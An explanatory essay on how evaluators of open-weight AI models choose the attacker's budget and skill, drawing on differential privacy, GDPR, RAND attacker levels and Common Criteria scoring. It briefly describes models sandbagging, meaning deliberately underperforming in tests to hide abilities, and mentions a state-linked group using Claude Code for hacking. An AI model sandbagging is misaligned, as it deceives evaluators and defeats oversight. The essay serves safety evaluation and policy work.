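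For 2020, the bureau switched to differential privacy, which adds carefully measured random noise to the statistics. Let D be the full dataset and D′ the same dataset without one person's record. If M is the publication method, including its noise, then for any set of possible results S:

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S)

If the agency sets ε to 0.1, including your record can make any published result at most about 11 per cent more likely, so an attacker learns almost the same about you whether or not you took part. Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023), in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, stress that this holds whatever the attacker believed beforehand. The agency therefore doesn't have to guess which databases other people own now or will own later.

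They also describe a rival proposal by Hotz and colleagues, who wanted a moratorium on differential privacy. Hotz and colleagues would estimate the chance that an attacker with particular outside information finds someone's record and learns something sensitive from it. Most people would want to know this number, but it depends on what information the attacker is assumed to have. Jarmin and colleagues, many of whom work for the bureau and were defending its choice, reply that the estimate may be far too low if that assumption is wrong or a new database appears.

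The noise makes statistics for small places less accurate. Alabama officials sued to stop it before the redistricting data came out in 2021, though the case was later dropped. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which oversees the bureau, banned noise altogether. According to Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), the bureau may now only publish less detailed statistics or withhold them. John Abowd, who led the bureau's change to differential privacy as its chief scientist, expects most political mapmakers to find the resulting data unusable. The Census Project's *STANDARD DEVIATIONS* (2026) reports that bureau leaders also read the ban as covering household swapping, so the bureau can't return to its 2010 method either.

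Both sides have to make a judgement about risk. If the bureau adds no noise, it still has to decide how much detail to remove, which depends on what outsiders know. If it uses differential privacy, it has to choose ε, and a guarantee against every possible attacker protects people very little when ε is large.

### Why an AI evaluator might assume the worst

No AI test offers a guarantee like the one from differential privacy. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that a test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of the software flaws of one type in a published test. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71 per cent in a single attempt and all of them when allowed several.

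Testers therefore have to be better than the attackers they represent. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs but may not match a state, and outsiders can't measure the gap because states keep their abilities secret. A company that keeps its model private gives its testers an advantage, such as access to a version that doesn't refuse requests. If it publishes the weights, attackers can do nearly everything the testers can.

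The two possible mistakes also have very different consequences. A developer that overestimates the danger can publish the weights later, as Tse and colleagues point out, but one that underestimates it can't take them back, and the harm may be catastrophic. Waiting does delay the benefits of release, however. Tse and colleagues note that hospitals and companies can run an open-weight model without sending sensitive data elsewhere, and that security teams can use it to find flaws in their own systems.

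In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) consider it "clearly unsafe" to release the weights of a model that shows dangerous capabilities once its safeguards are removed. They say customers might still safely use such a model through an interface with strong protections. They accept that even a test without safeguards only approximates the worst case.

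### Why an evaluator might prefer a realistic attacker

A test with no limit on the attacker's resources would give very different models the same result. In the invented example, the first model scored 60 after $1 million of fine-tuning, against a danger threshold of 50. Suppose a second model scores 25 after $1 million of fine-tuning and 60 after $50 million. An unlimited test would fail both models, while a test with a $1 million budget would fail only the first, which far more people could make dangerous.

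As the attacker's assumed budget grows, the attacker replaces more of what the developer built, and the score increasingly measures the attacker's spending. Assuming the worst case would also give developers less reason to make their models harder to misuse, because a company that had removed dangerous biology from its training data would get the same result as one that had not.

The most capable attackers may also have little use for the model. Barnett and Thiergart suggest that, if a model is not much better than human experts, a sophisticated group might find it easier to pursue its goals directly than to spend heavily on the model. They add that this changes if the model can do something the group can't, or can automate attacks on a large scale.

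The exception already seems to apply in hacking. The group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state presumably had skilled hackers, but still used Claude Code for much of the work. The argument is more convincing for biological weapons, since a state programme with laboratories and experienced virologists probably gains less from written advice.

### Bounding a person and bounding a model

Assuming a realistic attacker only makes sense if the danger comes from a person. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes two purposes of elicitation. "Human-bounding" elicitation estimates the most a person could get out of a model by prompting it, fine-tuning it or giving it tools. "Generalization-bounding" elicitation estimates how dangerously the model itself might behave if something in real use triggers behaviour that the tests did not.

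When the attackers are human, a team of testers stands in for them, and the evaluator compares the two groups' skill and labour. Redwood Research gives the example of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber all the lone terrorists who might use the model and are probably more skilled. The wider research community will know more than the contractors, but a lone terrorist can use only what that community publishes, which the contractors can also read.

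The comparison covers only the methods known at the time of the test. Redwood Research doubts that any team could stand in for all the machine-learning researchers who might later improve a public model.

When the concern is the model's own behaviour, evaluators have no human attacker's budget to estimate. A model might hide an ability by deliberately doing badly in a test, which researchers call sandbagging, and use it later. Testers can try to prevent this by training the model on the dangerous task, but the training has to penalise poor performance. This is difficult if the model knows a better strategy than the people who demonstrate the task or grade its answers.

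Barnett and Thiergart make the same distinction. An evaluator worried about misuse needs to know only what people could get the model to do, but a model acting for itself might use abilities that nobody has found. A developer can therefore argue that a hobbyist will spend only $100 on fine-tuning, but the hobbyist's budget doesn't limit what the model might do unprompted. Sandbagging could also make a misuse test unreliable, if an attacker's later training happened to restore an ability the model had hidden from the testers.

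### Comparing a model with what already exists

A third way to judge the result is by marginal risk, which means comparing the model with existing tools instead of with an absolute limit. Suppose people can already download a model that scores 58 after $1 million of fine-tuning. The new model's score of 60 is over the danger threshold, but it gives an attacker with $1 million to spend only two more points, and the developer might well call that negligible.

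Tse and colleagues want developers to do this analysis as well as worst-case testing. They would use the comparison to decide how much scrutiny a release needs. A model that exceeds the best closed models should get the most intensive testing and an outside audit, while one well below them needs only simple checks. They also note that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools.

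The answer depends on which attacker's existing tools the evaluator considers. Jarmin and colleagues describe the same problem with survey data. Publishing people's addresses and spending would tell their neighbours a great deal, but it may seem to add no risk if an agency worries only about a company like Amazon, which already has the addresses and purchases of much of the population. A model might likewise help a novice a lot and a state laboratory hardly at all, so an evaluator who looks only at the strongest attacker could miss most of the added danger.

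How people access the older model also matters. OpenAI compared its fine-tuned gpt-oss with o3, a closed model whose users it can monitor and cut off. Two models with the same score can therefore carry different risks.

The main objection is that small increases add up. Tse and colleagues warn that successive releases can raise the total risk substantially even when each looks acceptable by itself. If the best downloadable model scores 44 after fine-tuning, and developers ignore any increase of up to three points, the next four releases could score 47, 50, 53 and 56. The score would have risen by 12 points and crossed the danger threshold even though every developer followed the rule.

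Developers could prevent this by comparing every model with the starting score of 44. But by the fourth release, people can already download a model that scores 53, so blocking one that scores 56 would achieve much less than blocking the earlier ones. The objection therefore counts more against the rule than against the last developer to follow it. An absolute limit alongside the marginal test would have stopped the series earlier if all the developers had accepted it. Tse and colleagues suggest, more modestly, that developers periodically review whether the overall trend has shifted the right threshold for release.

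Statisticians call this problem composition. Two tables may each be safe to publish but together reveal someone's details, and the Census Bureau reviewed its 2010 products separately. With differential privacy, an agency can add up the limits on privacy loss, called ε. Two releases with an ε of 0.1 each have a combined ε of at most 0.2, so the agency can see the total and decide when to stop publishing. AI developers have no such measure of total risk. They also can't control what other developers publish, whereas the bureau controls every release of its own data.

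### Where the legal comparison breaks down

Privacy law addresses harm one person at a time. A dataset can expose millions of people, as the census attack suggests, but each of them is in the dataset, and the harm usually comes from what someone learns about them. An epidemic started with a model's help could kill thousands of people or more, and the victims might have no connection to the model.

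The severity of the harm also has little effect on the legal threshold. Jarmin and colleagues explain that US law generally protects all census answers, even those that seem harmless, and Recital 26 doesn't list severity among its factors. An evaluator who uses the EDPB's word "insignificant" has to account for severity separately, for example by multiplying the chance of an attack by the number of people it might kill.

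Identification is also closer to a yes-or-no matter than capability is. Each guess an attacker makes about a particular person is either right or wrong, although Abowd and colleagues object to treating a failure of privacy protection as all or nothing, because attackers' guesses can be more or less accurate. A model's help comes in degrees, and experts have to decide how much is too much.

This makes it harder to copy the Board's suggestion of starting with the simplified approach. Some datasets make identification impossible, so they pass at the first step. But almost any capable model could give somebody some help, so hardly any would pass a test of whether misuse is possible in theory. An evaluator could instead start with the strongest attack the testers can carry out, and skip the weaker attackers if the score stays well below the danger threshold. If the score crosses the threshold,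 the evaluator has to find out who else could do the same. However, a failed attack proves less than a finding that identification is impossible, because a better method may turn up later.

The two tests also have different consequences. A company that finds its data is personal can usually still use it if it follows the GDPR, so an overcautious answer mostly creates extra work. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data. A capability evaluation informs a single decision about a model, and other laws apply whatever the result. For open weights, an overcautious answer may mean no release at all. Tse and colleagues recommend considering options in between, such as staged releases or downloads for approved users only. These can keep many of the benefits of openness, but the developer loses control once an approved user passes on a copy.

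People can challenge a legal assessment in court, and the cases brought by Patrick Breyer and the Single Resolution Board made the recital's vague wording more definite. A developer usually chooses the attacker in its own tests, under a policy that it wrote and can change. Even if a court reviewed that choice, it might be too late. The Court of Justice ruled on the Banco Popular shareholders' comments in 2025, eight years after the Single Resolution Board took over the bank. After that long, a court can still order a company to change how it handles data, but it can't recall a model that people have been downloading for eight years.

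An earlier check by someone other than the developer could partly replace this kind of review. Bowen and colleagues want to require companies to give approved government bodies their results from both before and after safeguards are added. Officials who received these results before a release could still object to the attacker the developer had assumed.

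## How could an evaluator set the budget and skill for one release?

An official can challenge a developer's assumptions about the attacker only if the developer has described that attacker in some detail. AI companies rarely do this, but security engineers have long had to describe attackers for other purposes, and an evaluator could adapt their methods.

### Five levels of thief

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the research organisation RAND, examines how AI companies could prevent the theft of their models' weights. RAND consulted experts and sorted attackers into five levels of "operational capacity". *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same levels to the theft of training methods.

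| Level | People | Time | Budget for one operation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker |
| 2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Professional hacker working alone |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal group |
| 4 | 100 people with a variety of skills | A year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored group |
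| 5 | 1,000 people, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Top-priority operation by one of the most capable states |

If evaluators adopted these levels, readers would know roughly what "level 3" meant in any developer's report. But the budgets jump from $10,000 at one level to $1 million at the next, so an attacker who had to spend tens of thousands of dollars on biology data would fall between the two.

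An evaluator who writes "$1 million" also has to specify whether that includes wages, because the figure can otherwise mislead readers. If each of the ten professionals at level 3 costs $15,000 a month and they work for four months, wages take $600,000 of the $1 million. The attacker OpenAI imagined for gpt-oss, by contrast, had a seven-figure budget for computing alone.

RAND wrote the levels to describe thieves, so the skills they cover are mostly hacking, spying and physical break-ins, not fine-tuning or biology. The scale also assumes that attackers at each level can do everything those at lower levels can, which RAND acknowledges is a simplification. That assumption fits misuse less well than theft, because the richest attackers aren't always the best at fine-tuning.

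### Points for an attack

The Common Criteria, an international standard for testing security products such as smartcards, scores the attack rather than the attacker. Its manual for evaluators, *CEM:2022* (2022), assigns points for the time an attack takes, the expertise and equipment it needs, how much the attacker must know about the product, and how hard the product is to access. An attacker with "Basic" potential could carry out an attack that scores 0 to 9 points. The higher bands are Enhanced-Basic (10–13), Moderate (14–19), High (20–24) and beyond High (25 or more).

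An evaluator could score the fine-tuning of an open-weight model in the same way. In a hypothetical case, a team takes a month to make a model more dangerous and then posts the altered weights online.

| Factor | The team that alters the model | Someone who downloads the altered copy |
|---|---|---|
| Time | One month: 4 | One day: 0 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Layman: 0 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
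| Access | Unlimited: 0 | Unlimited: 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 14 (Moderate) | 0 (Basic) |

Open weights score 0 for access, because anyone can experiment on a copy for as long as they like without being noticed. If the team needed experts in two separate fields, such as machine learning and virology, expertise would score 8 instead of 6.

Smartcard evaluators already score the work of finding an attack separately from the work of repeating it. Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) requires this because somebody may publish a script that lets others repeat the attack. The evaluator then adds the two scores, because both phases make up the complete attack. In the invented case the sum would be 14, which hides how easy the attack has become for everyone after the first team, so an evaluator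 of open-weight models should report the two scores separately.

The points are conventions. The Common Criteria manual describes its values as "not mathematically proven" and lets evaluators adjust them for different technologies. It also warns that several weaknesses together may make a product easier to attack than their separate scores suggest. In a comparison of rating methods, GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure chips and devices, notes that multi-part attacks are "not really considered".

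Common Criteria has a reporting rule worth copying. Its evaluators don't have to look for attacks beyond the level they are testing, and such attacks don't make the product fail. But if they find one, they must report it as a "residual vulnerability", with the time, expertise and equipment it would take. Under the same rule, an AI evaluator who assumed an attacker with $10,000 and happened to learn what $100,000 could achieve would have to publish that too.

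### Attackers who expect to profit

RAND's levels and the Common Criteria points describe what an attack requires, but not how much an attacker would choose to spend. Willemson's *Fifty Shades of Personal Data* analyses that choice for someone who re-identifies people for money. Suppose the attacker finds that one of five people in a location dataset often visits a red-light district, and knows that one of the five is a politician. If the politician would pay €10,000 when the accusation is true, accusing the politician is worth €2,000 on average, even though the attacker hasn't identified anyone for certain.

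For a whole dataset, the attacker's expected gain T is the sum

T = Σ pᵢ / gᵢ

where pᵢ is what person i's identity is worth and gᵢ is the number of people it could still be. A rational attacker goes ahead if T is greater than the cost C. The attacker may pay C only once for the whole dataset. If the analysis costs €5,000 and the 10,000 people in the file are worth an average of €1 each, no single person justifies the expense, but the file does. Willemson objects that the GDPR considers the effort of identifying one person without spreading the cost over many.

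The same reasoning applies to a criminal gang that spends $50,000 altering a model and uses it against 100 companies, at a cost of $500 per company. An evaluator who based the gang's budget on the value of one victim could set it far too low.

Willemson also expects the gain to rise in steps, since a better result may require another dataset or a new method, and concludes that an analyst has to examine the full range of budgets. This is good advice for evaluators, who face the same problem when an AI model becomes more dangerous only after the attacker buys good biology data. Willemson's model is less useful for choosing a terrorist group's budget, because nobody can put a price on what the group hopes to gain. Willemson also acknowledges that the model leaves out the work of turning information into money.

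### One release, with invented numbers

An evaluator also needs to know which attackers matter most. The Frontier Model Forum suggests combining uplift with the number of potential actors, how likely they are to pursue harm, and their chance of success in real conditions. For each class of attacker, this gives:

extra successes per year = number of actors × yearly chance that one tries × added chance of success due to the model

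The result is therefore a marginal risk. Suppose a developer is about to publish the weights of a model that might help with one kind of severe attack. Every number in this example is invented.

| Class | Actors | Yearly chance that one tries | Added chance of success | Extra successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Skilled teams | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
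| Well-funded groups | 100 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Total | | | | 0.016 |

Together, the actors make about two attempts a year, and the model adds one success roughly every 62 years. Skilled teams contribute more than 60 per cent of the total, although they are neither the most numerous class nor the most capable. A developer who considered the actors one by one could dismiss them all, because even a well-funded group has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of trying in a given year.

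The table treats the classes as independent, but they may not be when anyone can share altered weights. Suppose a skilled team publishes an altered model that raises the hobbyists' added chance of success to 0.01. The hobbyists then contribute 0.01 instead of 0.001, and the total becomes 0.025 extra successes a year, or one every 40 years. Even if each of 10,000 skilled teams independently had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of publishing such a model within a year, at least one almost certainly would. In this example, 0.025 is therefore the better estimate.

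### How much to trust the total

The yearly chance that somebody tries is the hardest number to defend. The Common Criteria manual warns that, except at the extremes, it is difficult to derive the probability of an attack from an attacker's motivation. If the figure for skilled teams should be 0.001, ten times the estimate, the total rises from 0.016 to 0.106, or about one extra success every nine years. If it should be a tenth of the estimate, the total falls to 0.007 and the well-funded groups become the largest contributors. The total differs by a factor of 15 between these two cases.

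*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) proposes that experts give a range for each input and a computer repeatedly draw values from those ranges to produce a distribution of possible totals. This can change the estimate as well as show how uncertain it is. If the low, middle and high values for skilled teams are equally likely, the average total is 0.043, more than twice the 0.016 that comes from using the middle value alone, because the high value raises the average much more than the low one lowers it. But the simulation can't correct a mistaken belief that all the experts share.

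The simple formula also assumes that the model doesn't lead to more attempts. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes an increase in the chance of success from an increase in the number of attacks, which it calls "volume uplift". Suppose hobbyists succeed in 0.05 per cent of attempts without the model and 0.15 per cent with it, the same added chance of 0.001 as before. If the model also doubles their attempts from one a year to two, their expected successes per year rise from 0.0005 to 0.003. The increase is 0.0025, two and a half times the figure in the table.

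New attackers may be less capable than existing ones, however. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which divides cyberattackers into five tiers, uses a separate success rate for the extra attempts. In the top two tiers, this rate is lower than the one for established attackers because AI draws in less skilled people, most of whom fail.

A count of successes also leaves out how much harm each one does. If a successful hobbyist would kill 10 people, a skilled team 100 and a well-funded group 10,000, the original table implies 0.01, 1 and 50 extra deaths a year, so well-funded groups account for nearly all the expected harm. The cyber risk model therefore multiplies the number of successes by the harm from each, and also includes whether AI lets attackers choose larger and better-defended targets.

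The total is useful for finding the assumptions that affect the release decision, but it is too uncertain to settle that decision. In the example, the evaluator learns that skilled teams need careful testing and that testing hobbyists only with the model as released would be a serious mistake.

### Turning the classes into tests

The evaluator first has to name the classes of attacker, because a single "realistic attacker" would hide the differences between them, and then set a budget and skills for each class. The table continues the invented example from the first section, in which the model scored 45 after $100 of fine-tuning and 60 after $1 million, with a danger threshold of 50. It assumes that the score rises with the logarithm of spending.

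| Attacker | Skills | Fine-tuning budget, without wages | Starting point | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | Can follow a published recipe | $1,000 | Released model | About 49 |
| Hobbyist with an altered copy | Can download and run a model | Nothing | Skilled team's model | About 55 |
| Skilled team | Experienced engineers, no biologist | $50,000 | Released model | About 55 |
| Well-funded group | Engineers and trained biologists | $1 million | Released model | 60 |

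A full specification would also set each attacker's data, time and number of attempts, and raise the budgets to allow for falling costs. The verdict on hobbyists depends most on the second row, because they stay below the threshold if they have to do the fine-tuning themselves but reach it if they can download the skilled team's work.

The budgets are still guesses, so the evaluator should test at several levels, not only those in the table. Tests at $100, $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000 would add $111,100 to the cost of a $1 million test, or about 11 per cent, plus staff time. In this example, the score would pass 50 between $1,000 and $10,000. One more test at $3,000 would give a score of about 50.5 and narrow that range to $1,000 to $3,000.

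The evaluator should then report that range, not just that the model is "below the threshold for a realistic attacker." Readers who know that the model crosses the threshold at $1,000 to $3,000 can judge how many people could afford that, even if they disagree with the developer's choice of attacker.

The evaluator must still convert a score of 55 into an added chance of success before using it in the formula. In the general methodology, experts estimate how results on particular tests would change each part of the risk model. For biological attacks, this is probably the least reliable step, because there are so few real cases to check the estimates against.

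Finally, the evaluator has to state what the tests left out. In this example, that might include state programmes, paid laboratory experiments and unpublished techniques. It should also include help from other models. The Frontier Model Forum points out that an attacker could combine a model that is good at generating ideas with another that is good at practical details, and a test of either alone would not show what the two can do together.

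### Who chooses the attacker, and who checks?

The developer knows the model best but also wants to release it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulation should require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. These assumptions include that the evaluators have drawn out enough of the model's ability, that they have considered every relevant kind of attack, and that a model which fails the substitute tasks would also fail the dangerous ones.

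They also want development of high-risk systems to stop if a developer can't justify its assumptions. This would give companies a strong reason to justify them, but the assumptions would have to hold "with very high probability". They themselves think many common assumptions can't currently meet a high standard. Requiring developers to declare their assumptions is easier to defend, and would be useful without the automatic halt. A developer that had to write "we assume that no skilled team will publish an altered copy" might realise how weak that assumption was.

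A declaration is more convincing if the developer makes it before seeing the results. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers sometimes record their methods, scoring rules and planned analysis in advance, which makes it harder to adjust the criteria afterwards. It adds that this may be undesirable when testers find flaws in an experiment only while running it. A developer could get most of the benefit by choosing the assumed attackers and the danger threshold in advance, letting testers improve their methods, and publishing the reason for any later change. It should also show reviewers the threshold, which OpenAI did not do when METR reviewed its gpt-oss tests.

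Outside testers also need enough access to imitate the attacker. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access. At the lowest, testers can query the model, including a version that doesn't refuse, but can't train it. They can therefore imitate someone who has removed the refusals, but not someone who fine-tunes the model on biology papers. The middle level allows fine-tuning on the testers' own data, and the highest gives full access to the model's internal workings and the developer's internal test reports.

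Charnock and colleagues think companies could provide the middle level today. They consider fine-tuning access especially valuable for models that users can modify. The risk that outsiders will leak valuable secrets is a weaker objection when the developer is about to publish the weights anyway, though it still partly applies to training data and to a model the developer may decide not to release.

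Testers also need time. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the 20 business days in the EU's Code. In a week, testers can look for obvious weaknesses but usually can't design a new test or repeat one that failed. A week-long outside check may therefore cover a much weaker attacker than the one the developer specified.

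### How to pass with a weak attacker

A developer can get the answer it wants without falsifying any result. In the invented example, it could choose the hobbyist with $1,000 and report a score of about 49. It could also assume a well-funded group that gets only one attempt, or a "novice" who knows no biology and can't find an altered model online. Each choice might sound reasonable to a reader who didn't see the alternatives.

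The way a developer divides attackers into classes can also affect whether a release passes. Suppose its policy blocks a release if any class adds more than 0.008 successes a year. The skilled teams in the first calculation add 0.01, so the release fails. If the developer splits them into 5,000 academic teams and 5,000 commercial ones, each class adds 0.005 and the release passes, although the model and its users are the same. A limit on the total across all classes would prevent this.

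A regulator or industry body could make it harder for developers to choose a convenient attacker by publishing a standard set that every developer must test against. The set would need regular revision as costs fell, and developers might train their models to do well against those attackers specifically. Testing at several budgets gives some protection, because a developer would have to hide some results as well as choose a convenient budget.

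Publishing the whole curve also lets attackers see how much they need to spend. Barnett and Thiergart would let a developer withhold assumptions from the public if disclosing them would be unsafe, for example by alerting attackers to a new method. The developer could give the exact budget and method to outside reviewers and publish only a broad range. But the reviewers should receive the results before the release, and the developer should not decide whether the withheld part matters.

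The Common Criteria also lets whoever writes a product's security claims choose the level of attacker the product should resist. This is less of a problem there, because a buyer who wants more protection can look for a product tested at a higher level. The people an attacker might harm with an open-weight model usually have no such choice, so they have a stronger claim to a level set by someone other than the developer.
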